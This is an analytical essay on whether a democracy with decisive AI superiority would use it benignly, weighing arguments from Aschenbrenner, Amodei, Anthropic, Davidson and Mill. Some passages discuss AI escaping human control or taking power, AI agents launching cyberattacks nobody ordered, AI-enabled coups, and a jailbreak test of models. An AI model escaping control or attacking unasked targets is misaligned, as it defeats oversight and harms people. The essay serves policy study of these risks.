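# Whether a democracy would use decisive AI superiority benignly

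## Decisive strategic advantage and how AI might give one to a state

Governments and technology companies increasingly treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national power, and many people in democratic countries want democracies to lead in it. Part of their case is the assumption that a liberal state with overwhelming AI power would use it well, either leaving other states alone or helping democracy to spread, while an authoritarian state would use it to control its own people, and perhaps everyone else, permanently. The United States is the leading democracy in AI and China is its main authoritarian rival, so most of the debate concerns those two countries.

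In this debate, liberal democracy means government by competitive elections, limited by courts, rights, a free press and a legislature able to check the executive. In an autocracy, free elections cannot remove the rulers and independent institutions do not bind them. Actual states fall between the two and can move in either direction. Both definitions describe how a state governs its own people, not how it treats people outside its borders, who have no vote there and little standing in its courts. The assumption that a democracy would use decisive AI superiority benignly requires its conduct at home to carry over to its conduct abroad.

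### What makes an advantage decisive

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. He was thinking mainly of an AI system, or the project that built it, but the definition fits a state equally well.

Decisive strategic advantage is a demanding standard. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that it depends on what everyone else has at the time, so a technology that would have allowed its owner to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the ability to destroy. Russia and the United States can each devastate most of the world's large cities, but neither can tell the other what to do.

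Bostrom also uses the term singleton for a world order with a single effective decision-making agency at the top. A global dictatorship would be a singleton, and so would a world government that states set up by treaty. Whoever holds a decisive strategic advantage could create a singleton but need not. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts that Bostrom thought human holders have reasons to hold back that an artificial system might lack.

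More familiar kinds of superiority fall short of a decisive strategic advantage. A state with an ordinary technological lead has something its rivals can still copy. A state with military primacy can expect to win most battles, but attacking a nuclear-armed opponent could still be suicidal. A hegemon sets many of the rules of trade and security, but it gets its way largely because other states benefit from cooperating, and they can refuse if they accept the consequences. Refusing would not work against a state with a decisive strategic advantage, even if all other states refused together.

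A state can be much stronger than its opponents without having a decisive advantage. Writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States outclassed its opponents by every measure and still, on this reading, failed to get the governments it wanted. A more extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have driven off attempts at contact with stone-age tools. The comparison is awkward because no industrial state has had much to gain from subduing the island, which Mateusz partly concedes. Still, India has enough force to take North Sentinel but no way to do so without killing many of the people who live there. Mateusz therefore defines the advantage that advocates of an AI race seem to want as one that would let the United States impose its values without causing unacceptable moral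 harm. By that definition, a government with fewer scruples could manage with a smaller lead.

### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal writes that leaders of the frontier laboratories commonly believe superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if "scaling laws" continue to hold. Under these laws, models improve at a predictable rate as developers add computing power and data. Other researchers are more sceptical.

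An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. Once AI systems do AI research as well as people, developers can run many copies at high speed, and each generation helps build a more capable successor. This could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose, hypothetically, that one country is six months ahead when its AI begins to advance research at ten times the old pace. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has made what would once have been five years of progress. Nobody knows how fast such a loop would run or where it would level off, and Mateusz sees this uncertainty as a reason to doubt that the United States can plan on a decisive advantage, even if one is possible in principle.

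### The military route

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the military argument prominent in 2024. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a section of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He expected the advances to include hacking that could cripple much of an adversary's forces, swarms of autonomous drones, and impenetrable missile defences.

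*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a more gradual account. A state with a large enough lead in AI could first use it to interfere with its adversaries' AI development. With its lead protected, it could then build an economic and industrial advantage, and eventually a military one, so much of the lead's effect would come before any new weapon existed.

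People often compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes this comparison and objects that the analysis it comes from does not explain precisely how the balance of power would shift. The history is also an imperfect guide because Cortés was helped by large numbers of local allies and by smallpox. In addition, the Aztecs could not retaliate by destroying Spanish cities, whereas China and Russia can destroy American ones.

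That last difference is the main obstacle on the military route. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib write in Lawfare that nuclear deterrence kept the United States and the Soviet Union from total war because whichever side attacked first could expect the other to destroy it in a second strike. To break deterrence, a state must be able to prevent that second strike. It might find every missile silo, mobile launcher and submarine and destroy them all at once, which strategists call a counterforce strike. It might also disable the systems that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down whatever the victim launches.

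AI could plausibly help with each of these. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* lists several "wonder-weapons", including a cyberattack that fully disarms the enemy and sensing good enough to reveal where the enemy keeps its nuclear arsenal. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research and development could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. The leading state could then quickly build what it needs for a counterforce strike, and states with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time.

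Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani think nuclear deterrence will probably survive advances in AI. In their 80,000 Hours interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), they treat this question as central to the whole AI competition. If deterrence holds, even a state far ahead in AI will face strict limits on what it can impose on a nuclear-armed rival. If it fails, the leading state could have an unrivalled ability to threaten and coerce others.

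Arithmetic supports their verdict. An attacker that destroyed 98% of a force of 300 warheads would leave six, enough to kill millions of people, and it could not rehearse the attack to find out whether it would do better. Even if AI made a disarming strike more likely to succeed, it would not make one safe to try. Coercion would be easier, however, because a government that doubted whether its weapons would survive might give in to threats it would once have ignored. AI could therefore weaken deterrence well before anyone could be confident of defeating it.

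Perry World House adds that even with new weapons, powerful states would still face constraints, and perhaps worse ones, in turning military capability into the political results they want.

### The economic route

A state might also reach a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson explains how in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), though he calls his conclusions tentative.

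Economies have lately grown at a roughly constant percentage rate. If two of them grow at the same rate, their relative sizes never change: a country with 1.5 times its neighbour's output today will still have 1.5 times as much in a century. AGI, together with robots, could end this pattern. People take decades to raise and train, but a country could turn extra output directly into extra labour by building more chips and machines. More output would buy more labour, which would produce more output, and the growth rate itself would rise as the economy grew. Davidson represents this with a hyperbolic equation:

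Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's initial output, Y(t) is its output after t years, and the constant k sets the strength of the feedback. The equation implies that an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. As kY₀t approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and output approaches infinity. A country with a larger Y₀ reaches that point sooner.

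If a leader starts with an output of 60 and a follower with 40, setting k at 1/1800 makes the leader's curve diverge to infinity at year 30.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share | Leader's growth rate per year | Follower's growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| 15 | 120 | 60 | 67% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 27 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 33% | 5.6% |
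| 29.7 | about 6,000 | about 118 | 98% | 333% | 6.5% |

Over the first fifteen years, the leader's share rises by only seven percentage points, slowly enough for a rival to attribute the rise to good policy or luck. Nearly all the divergence comes at the end, and the leader's share passes 99% about eight weeks before year 30. The follower ends up almost three times as rich as when it started, but too small relative to the leader to resist it.

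No real economy can reach infinite output, so the equation must stop applying before year 30. The argument requires only that growth become very fast for a while, with output doubling every couple of years. Davidson finds it plausible that both cognitive labour and physical infrastructure could eventually double in weeks, but acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

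The equation also assumes that countries don't trade. Because they do, the larger trading bloc grows faster. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else continued, the other three-quarters would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to use this strategy. Davidson thinks an AI leader could reach that level. Britain's weight in the world economy grew about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to roughly 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

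Another difficulty is that no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on firms in many countries, and if the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover, among much else, what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip-production machines. Davidson does not think this rules out a decisive advantage. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. It could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw to obtain terms that preserved its lead. In an economy that doubled every year, growth would soon make up for the lost output.

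Davidson finds the spread of technology the hardest objection to answer. Copying a technology is easier than discovering it, which is how Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades. AI has followed the same pattern. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques, and OpenAI made systems like o1 easier to reproduce merely by announcing o1 with a graph of its performance. Rivals can train their own models on the outputs of any model a company sells access to, and they can buy a robot and take it apart.

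Commercial incentives would push the same way. AGI would supply abundant thinking, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American companies would compete to serve them. Davidson imagines American AI teaching German workers to build new kinds of robot in existing German factories. Those robots would be in Germany, and so would the next generation they built. To prevent this, the US government would have to bar American companies from making a large share of their most profitable sales. The country would end up poorer than it could have been, for the sake of a larger share of the world's output.

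Davidson concludes that the leading AI country, whether the United States or China, probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. An open, commercial democracy that carried on as usual would tend to give away its economic lead. Restricting the technology would conflict with values that many Americans hold, particularly if it shut out other democracies. Davidson suggests that it might happen anyway in two circumstances. The United States and its allies might try together to outgrow authoritarian countries, extending the export controls that already restrict China's access to AI chips. Or a small group might seize control of the United States and pursue dominance for its own sake.

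If a country gained a large lead, it could make that lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, and a country with 90% of world output might claim a similar share of the rest of the solar system's resources before other countries caught up. Davidson sets aside whether the other countries would use force to prevent any of this.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, tests the economic idea with a fuller model. The model tracks the gaps between two economies in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it and their hardware. Sytsma ran it thousands of times over wide ranges of assumptions. Either imitation and the practical difficulties of building things eroded the lead, or even modest leads compounded into extreme dominance. An intelligence explosion was sufficient for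 extreme dominance but not necessary, because deployment can generate data that improves the AI, and profits can pay for more hardware. Followers who acted while the gap was small did much better than those who waited. The model shows that a runaway lead is possible under a wide range of conditions, but it cannot be used to estimate how likely one is. It also assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that its owners can deploy it reliably.

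### Why AGI might not become dominance

Jacob Stokes doubts the step that Sytsma's model takes for granted. In *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he argues that building AGI would not automatically give either the United States or China geopolitical dominance. The state would still need to convert AGI into wealth, power and influence, which requires AGI that can do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. Stokes expects that this conversion could sometimes prove unworkable.

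Stokes proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift the balance between the two countries:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- consolidated influence over the global information environment;
- new military capabilities;
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI pursues aims that its makers did not intend or escapes their authority;
- downstream political effects.

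The list includes ways of losing power as well as gaining it. A state that lost control of its AGI might do itself more harm than any rival could. Political effects could also hurt the leading state, and CNAS advises Washington to soften AGI's impact so that it does not damage social cohesion at home and abroad. Stokes warns that there may be no clear, observable moment when AGI arrives. A government could then have a large lead without knowing it, or wrongly believe it had one.

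Stokes calls the method "informed speculation", and both sides of the argument rely mostly on it. Neither Stokes nor Davidson expects invention alone to bring dominance, but they disagree about how hard the remaining work would be. A superintelligence good enough at planning, engineering and persuasion could do much of that work itself, which is why people who expect AI to go far beyond the human level tend to worry less about the difficulty of turning inventions into dominance. Stokes has the stronger argument for AI near the human level, because the state would still need to build the factories, equip the forces and persuade or compel other governments while its rivals reacted.

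### Power without so many people

Governments have always needed many soldiers, police officers, clerks and engineers to carry out their orders. David Hume observed in 1741 that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have nothing but opinion to support them. A ruler can punish a soldier who disobeys, but only if other soldiers obey. When the leaders of the Moscow coup of August 1991 wanted to storm the Russian parliament, officers of the elite units they were counting on refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

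AI may reduce this dependence, because machines that follow orders do not need pay and do not tell outsiders what they have seen. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how this could happen inside a country. AI systems could develop powerful autonomous weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle. Company executives or officials could demand exclusive access to the most capable systems, citing security. In the extreme case, one person could have millions of superintelligent systems working on a seizure of power.

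The same dependence has limited what governments can do abroad. An occupying power needs garrisons, interpreters and local officials willing to serve it, as well as voters or party members at home who will tolerate the casualties. Turning military strength into political results is hard partly because so many people have to cooperate, and a state whose machines could patrol and administer a foreign city would need far fewer of them. Democracies and autocracies have both faced this limit, so a government's past good behaviour may be partly due to this limit as well as to its character.

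## The argument for a democratic lead, premise by premise

The democratic lead argument holds that democracies should gain a clear lead in AI because they would use it better than autocracies. Its advocates rarely write it out in steps, but it depends on six premises:

1. Some state or bloc may gain a decisive or near-decisive advantage from AI.
2. If democracies do not gain it, an autocracy will.
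3. An autocracy would use it to establish lasting control over its own people, and perhaps over everyone else.
4. A democracy would stay democratic while holding it.
5. A democracy would use it benignly, either through restraint or by spreading democracy.
6. Seeking the lead would not itself bring disaster.

Advocates have written most about the first three premises, which explain why losing would be terrible, and much less about what a democracy would do after winning. The fifth premise also contains a choice between practising restraint and spreading democracy. Restraint means holding overwhelming power over other states without using it to change their governments, territory or policies, except in defence. Spreading democracy means using force, pressure, inducement or example to make other states democratic. A state can do both towards the same autocracy only if it spreads democracy by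 example alone.

### 2024: leave China alone, or win it over

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects a winning democracy to show restraint. In *Situational Awareness* he uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the power it would have. The coalition's weapons were twenty to thirty years ahead of Iraq's, and it destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost tens of thousands. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast.

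Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China and its other adversaries a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. It would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety norms and a nonproliferation regime. He models the deal on the nuclear regime, in which states that accepted the rules received help with civilian nuclear technology, and American military power backed the rules. Under this deal the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would stay in power, although Aschenbrenner regards its rule as a danger to the world. He does not discuss what the United States would do if China refused, or how long the guarantee would last.

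He gives modest reasons for trusting a democracy. He writes that he does not know what the right values are, and that he prefers free societies because they can experiment, compete and correct their errors. He also expects that anyone who held superintelligence would be strongly tempted to crush dissent and impose a grand plan. He hopes Americans will resist by relying on the wisdom of their constitution's framers. The error correction he values is mostly domestic, since no foreign government could make a completely dominant United States undo a mistake that Americans were content with.

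Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed something closer to spreading democracy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes and attacks the proposal in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). A coalition of democracies, which Amodei calls an "entente", would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and slowing its adversaries' access to chips. It would use military superiority as a threat and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in exchange for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. The most hostile states would become so isolated that they would be better off if they stopped competing with democracies. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union dissolved. Adversaries would have to stop competing, but he left open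 whether they would also have to hold free elections.

### 2026: contain, weaken and set the rules

By 2026 Amodei was writing more about containment. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argues that an intelligence explosion may give the leader a runaway advantage, and that no authoritarian country should reach that point first. He says a coalition of the United States and its allies that was dominant in AI could defend itself against autocracies, contain them and limit their use of AI for repression. He also wants democracies' intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He presents all this as defence, but it is hard to reconcile with leaving other governments alone.

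Amodei wants more than restraint because, besides conquest, he fears a world divided among several autocratic blocs whose powerful AI lets them repress their own people indefinitely, with no bloc able to overpower the others. A democracy that left China alone would do nothing for people in China, so Aschenbrenner's deal is inadequate for anyone who wants democracies to lead partly for those people's sake. Amodei also suggests that autocracy may become an unacceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. He proposes an international taboo that would class some uses of AI as crimes against humanity, but does not explain how a coalition would enforce it against a nuclear-armed government.

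He also does not assume that democracies will behave well at home. He ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second on his list of threats, after the CCP, and asks for limits on what their governments may do with AI.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, is milder. Under its proposal, coalition members would share chips with one another, deny them to adversaries, cooperate on defence and reject AI-powered repression, while each kept full authority over its own affairs. Less democratic countries could join if they met the standards, and the coalition would make staying outside less and less attractive. However, Amodei promises this autonomy only to members, and he aims to "contain and outcompete" governments that remain committed to repression.

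Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) is even vaguer about what democracies would do with victory. The company wants the United States and its allies to have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. They would gain it by tightening export controls on chips and stopping Chinese laboratories from distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs). Democracies would use the time to set rules and norms for AI. Their superiority would deter aggression and give the United States leverage over China on AI governance, trade and strategic competition. Anthropic calls the lead a prerequisite for "favorable terms with authoritarian states" but does not say what the terms would be. It also expects a continuing contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line. If that is right, no moment of victory will force a democracy to decide what to do with its power. Yet Anthropic's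 preferred scenario ends in 2028 with an American advantage that is "overwhelming" and still growing.

Anthropic gains commercially from some of these policies, since export controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company is already winning the commercial race and is preparing to sell shares to the public, citing a potential market of $30 trillion. This commercial interest is a reason to check the steps Anthropic asserts most briefly, but it does not refute the argument, because a company can profit from a sound policy.

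In September 2026 Amodei changed his advice about speed. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had told them to attack. Amodei wants companies to let in outside evaluators, and companies in democracies to agree on common limits. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

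Amodei still wants democracies to stay ahead. He thinks they can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them and could then dominate them militarily (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He cites Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, on the danger of a Chinese lead. In June Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest AI risk facing the United States (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was warning that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026), though neither warning covers what would follow an American victory.

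### Acting well and acting better

People who argue for a democratic lead may mean that a democracy with decisive AI superiority would act well, or just that it would act better than an autocracy. Evidence about how badly the CCP would behave supports only the second claim, which could be true even if a democracy would behave badly too.

The absolute version is much harder to establish because several uncertain things must all go right. Suppose a democracy does gain the advantage. For the outcome to be good, the race must not have ended in disaster, the country must remain a democracy, and it must use its power benignly. If each of these has an 80% chance, given that the ones before it have held, the chance of all three is

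0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about 51%. Someone who is fairly confident of every step should therefore regard the whole as close to a coin toss. At 90% each the result is 73%, and at 70% it is 34%. If the three figures are separate estimates, made without assuming that the other premises hold, the combined chance could lie anywhere between 40% and 80%. It would probably be above 51%, because a country whose courts and elections survive is also more likely to behave well abroad.

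The comparative version of the argument holds even if a democratic victory has only a 51% chance of producing an acceptable outcome, as long as an autocracy would do worse. If an autocracy with the same advantage had only a 10% chance, a democratic victory would be far preferable, but it would still carry a 49% chance of a bad outcome.

The size of that preference depends on whether anyone can control the AI. In the comments on *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post, one participant argues that who builds the AI first matters a great deal only if humans keep control of it. If AI itself leads to doom, it hardly matters whether Americans or Chinese built it. In the commenter's example, humans keep control in 5% of cases, so the expected benefit of a democratic victory is a twentieth of what it would be if control were certain. Another participant objects that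 there are other options besides building a doomsday weapon or watching someone else build it.

The remaining option is that nobody gains the advantage, and the comparative version does not address it. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a world without a winner has a 70% chance of turning out acceptably. Let *q* be the chance that an autocracy will gain the advantage if democracies do not seek it, and assume that democracies always succeed if they do. Seeking the lead is then the better choice only if

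0.51 > 0.10*q* + 0.70(1 − *q*)

which is true when *q* is above about 32%. With a 90% chance of an acceptable outcome in a world without a winner, the threshold rises to 49%. With a 50% chance, seeking the lead is better whatever *q* is. Two people who agree completely about the CCP, and about the United States, could still disagree about the race because they differ over how likely China is to win by default, or over how safe a world without a winner would be.

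### Would any lead be decisive?

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks a "lead in AI" is too vague an idea to support the conclusions people draw from it. He lists a dozen things in which a country might lead, including cyber offence, robotics, manufacturing and the use of AI in institutions. The United States could have the best model for difficult mathematics while China had AI in more of its factories, vehicles and hospitals. An American company might release the world's best model in September and lose that position in October. Bauschard thinks the lead that matters is a material difference in capability that changes what one side can do to the other. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, argues that many US policymakers and think tanks treat the competition as zero-sum and assume that whoever first reaches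 something like AGI wins. If that is right, they assume a lead would be decisive without first establishing that it would make such a difference.

Amodei answers that a large enough lead in models would produce the other leads. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he imagines a data centre containing the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with ten million each assigned to drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. He suggests that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Bauschard, like Stokes, doubts that a lead in models would produce the others so easily, because the drones would still need minerals, factories and transport to the battlefield.

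One recent case does meet Bauschard's test. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic says that, with the model's help, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws. That advantage would have been serious, but temporary and limited to one field, and defenders with a similar model could have reduced it by making repairs. The case supports the "near-decisive" part of the first premise better than the "decisive" part.

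Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei says in discussing safety that AI may escape human control, but he treats the same systems as obedient tools of national governments when he turns to China. Bauschard asks why the United States would still control AI that had become powerful enough to make factories, alliances and energy supplies unimportant. This is a serious problem for the whole argument, because the more powerful AI must be to give anyone a decisive advantage, the harder it is to be confident that a race to build it would end safely. An advocate would have to show that methods of control will improve as fast as capabilities, or that the leader will have time to wait for them.

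### Would an autocracy win otherwise?

Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, rejects the claim that China will win if the United States paces its AI development. He thinks the claim misreads Beijing's capabilities. His title refers to the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States had more.

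Anthropic's own figures give Vagle some support. *2028* cites a forecast that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites another study's estimate that American AI would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's if the United States tightened its restrictions. A country with so few chips would struggle to take the lead on its own.

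Yet Anthropic puts the American lead in models at only "several months" or more. It attributes the difference to smuggled chips, Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and distillation. In 2024 Aschenbrenner also warned that China might steal the algorithms, or an entire trained model, and then build more generating capacity and data centres than the United States. China could therefore come close to the frontier without the resources to reach it alone. The missile gap is an imperfect precedent, because missiles cannot be copied in this way.

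If China's progress depends on American models, however, American speed also helps China. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China as well, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable models to draw on. Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead assumes that Chinese projects would continue at their old pace. To the extent that those projects rely on distillation, they would slow down too, and democracies could slow down by more than he allows. The effect is limited because a laboratory that has caught up by copying can start doing its own research.

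The second premise also fails if governments can arrange for nobody to win. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt the development of superintelligence until it could proceed safely. It would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people could still use current AI. Because neither government trusts the other, much of the proposal concerns verification.

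Aschenbrenner considers such treaties fanciful. When the superpowers reduced their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have changed little. An agreement to stop short of superintelligence would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, where a little cheating could bring an enormous advantage. If a few months' lead is decisive, each government will be tempted to cheat and will expect the other to cheat too.

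His objection is strongest where cheating is easy to hide. Large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors could look for, but a small team working on better algorithms would be much harder to find. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also treats international restraint as the difficult case, but warns against dismissing it, because political will could change dramatically once AI begins to transform the world and governments have made efforts on the necessary scale before. Amodei has moved somewhat in this direction. In January he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for biological weapons. By September the last step of his plan was an attempt at global coordination, though he warned that some steps might be much harder than others.

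### Is seeking the lead too dangerous?

Tegmark calls the entente strategy a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides lose if either reaches the finish. He argues that developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and that an American attempt to win would almost guarantee a Chinese one, with both sides neglecting safety to go faster. If he is right, how well a democracy would have used its victory doesn't matter, because the machines would have taken power from it.

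Tegmark would have each country concentrate on "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for specific goals. Companies could sell any tool that met national safety standards. Before deploying AGI, they would have to show that they could control it, with numerical guarantees like those regulators require for jet engines. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as both have for medicines and aircraft, and then to press other countries to follow. The two governments would not need to trust each other at the start, but both would have to agree with him about the danger. A government that thought AGI was probably controllable would see its rival's caution as a chance to get ahead.

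Advocates of a democratic lead reply that the lead is a safety measure. Aschenbrenner argues that a country two months ahead has no time to spare, whereas one two years ahead can pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that its systems are safe. Anthropic makes the same point about a close race, and adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. It cites a US government test that used a common jailbreaking technique to make openly malicious requests. A model from China's DeepSeek went along with 94% of them, while American models went along with 8%.

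This reply works only if the leader uses its lead for safety and the lead is long enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If democracies may slow down only by the length of their lead, and that lead is several months, they cannot gain a year or two by acting alone. They would first have to lengthen the lead, as Anthropic proposes, or persuade China to slow down too. While they lengthened it, the systems that worry Amodei would keep improving.

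A coalition of democracies would also be unable to control some of the dangers. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whichever side their government was on, as would a catastrophic loss of control over AI. Amodei hopes that the whole world will eventually join his coalition. Until then, the governments most likely to lose control of an AI might be the ones with the least reason to share information with the coalition.

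Other critics invoke the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look to another like preparations for attack, so the second state arms in response. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring this dilemma and says the word "entente" recalls the alliances that preceded the First World War. The magazine also argues that a government's repression at home does not show that it is aggressive abroad, and that the United States has the worse record of using force in this century. This directly challenges the comparative version, though China has been weaker than the United States throughout that period, so its record is limited evidence of what it would do with overwhelming power.

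Amodei could reply that the dilemma describes states that misunderstand each other's defensive aims, and that China's aims are not purely defensive. Even so, Beijing would have good reason to feel threatened by a coalition whose leading advocate wants to weaken autocracies from the inside. Bauschard warns that if the American lead kept growing, China might decide to act before the lead became permanent. A milder response would still affect the case for the lead as a safety margin. If the American effort to get 24 months ahead caused China to double its spending and abandon what caution it had, the United States might end up with less time for safety than it started with.

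## What would count as benign use: restraint, spreading democracy and making it permanent

Almost any government can describe its use of force as defensive, so the exception for defence in the definition of restraint needs a limit. Here it covers responses to an attack that is under way or clearly about to begin, but not preventive war, which means attacking a rival to stop it from becoming stronger later.

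Some advocates of a democratic lead also hope the result will last. Entrenchment means making a form of government so secure that later generations could not easily replace it. A state could entrench its own democracy without changing other governments, or entrench democracy everywhere. It could also entrench the present mixture of democracies and autocracies by leaving every government in place and preventing others from changing them.

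Restraint conflicts with spreading democracy, but democracies have usually been too weak for the conflict to be obvious. When Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian revolution in 1956, American leaders could truthfully say that intervening might start a nuclear war. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would not have that excuse. Leaving an autocracy alone would mean choosing to let its people stay unfree, while removing its rulers would mean overriding the country's independence and deciding for its people how they should be governed.

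### Disarming rivals and blocking their AI

If the leading state disabled every other country's nuclear weapons overnight without hurting anyone, nuclear war between the great powers would become impossible, which would be an enormous benefit. The act would still breach restraint, because it would override the defence policy of every other nuclear-armed country, including Britain and France, which were not about to attack the leading state. It would not spread democracy either, since a dictator without nuclear weapons could still use his police to stay in power.

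In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill condemned starting a war for one's own interest except to avert "an obviously impending wrong". Beaumont's *John Stuart Mill on the Suez Canal and the limits of self-defence* draws attention to the essay's lesser-known early pages, which discuss Britain's attempt to stop other countries from building the canal. Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, opposed it because France might one day send warships through it to attack British India. Mill thought this danger did not justify depriving the world of the canal. He wrote that if a nation treated whatever was good for humanity as bad for itself, the rest of the world would be entitled to unite and break its power. Other countries could not do this to a state with a decisive strategic advantage, even if they united.

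Advanced AI is more like the canal than a missile. If the leading state sabotaged every other country's AI, it might prevent some attacks, but it would also destroy work on medicine, energy and much else. In *On Liberty*, published the same year, Mill argued that a government could ban poisons if people used them only for murder, but that they have useful purposes too. By his standard, the leading state could stop a laboratory that was evidently preparing a biological weapon, but could not close every laboratory because one might do so later.

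Refusing to sell chips is milder than sabotage because other countries keep whatever they can make for themselves. A complete block would stop any other country from ever catching up. It would make the ranking of states permanent, even if every government stayed in office and no border moved. That would entrench one country's supremacy rather than democracy, and it would constrain democratic allies as much as autocratic rivals.

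The best defence of a block is that uncontrolled AI would endanger everyone. A state that believed this could propose a rule that also bound itself. In *The Law of Peoples*, John Rawls (1999) says that a people proposing a rule must think it reasonable for other peoples to accept, as well as for itself to propose. A shared halt to dangerous research could pass this test, but it is hard to see how a rule that let only one country build superintelligence could.

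### Whether outsiders can free a people

Mill also argued that, as a general rule, a free country should not help another people overthrow its own rulers. He thought the only reliable sign that a people was ready for free government was that enough of them were willing to face hardship and danger to get it. Liberty given to them by foreigners would have "nothing real, nothing permanent", because people who had not valued it enough to fight for it would soon lose it to a general or a group of conspirators. He also thought that fighting for freedom taught people to value it and to put their country's interest above their own. Mill considered the objection that nobody learns to be free under a tyrant, and accepted that it would be decisive if intervention really did make people free.

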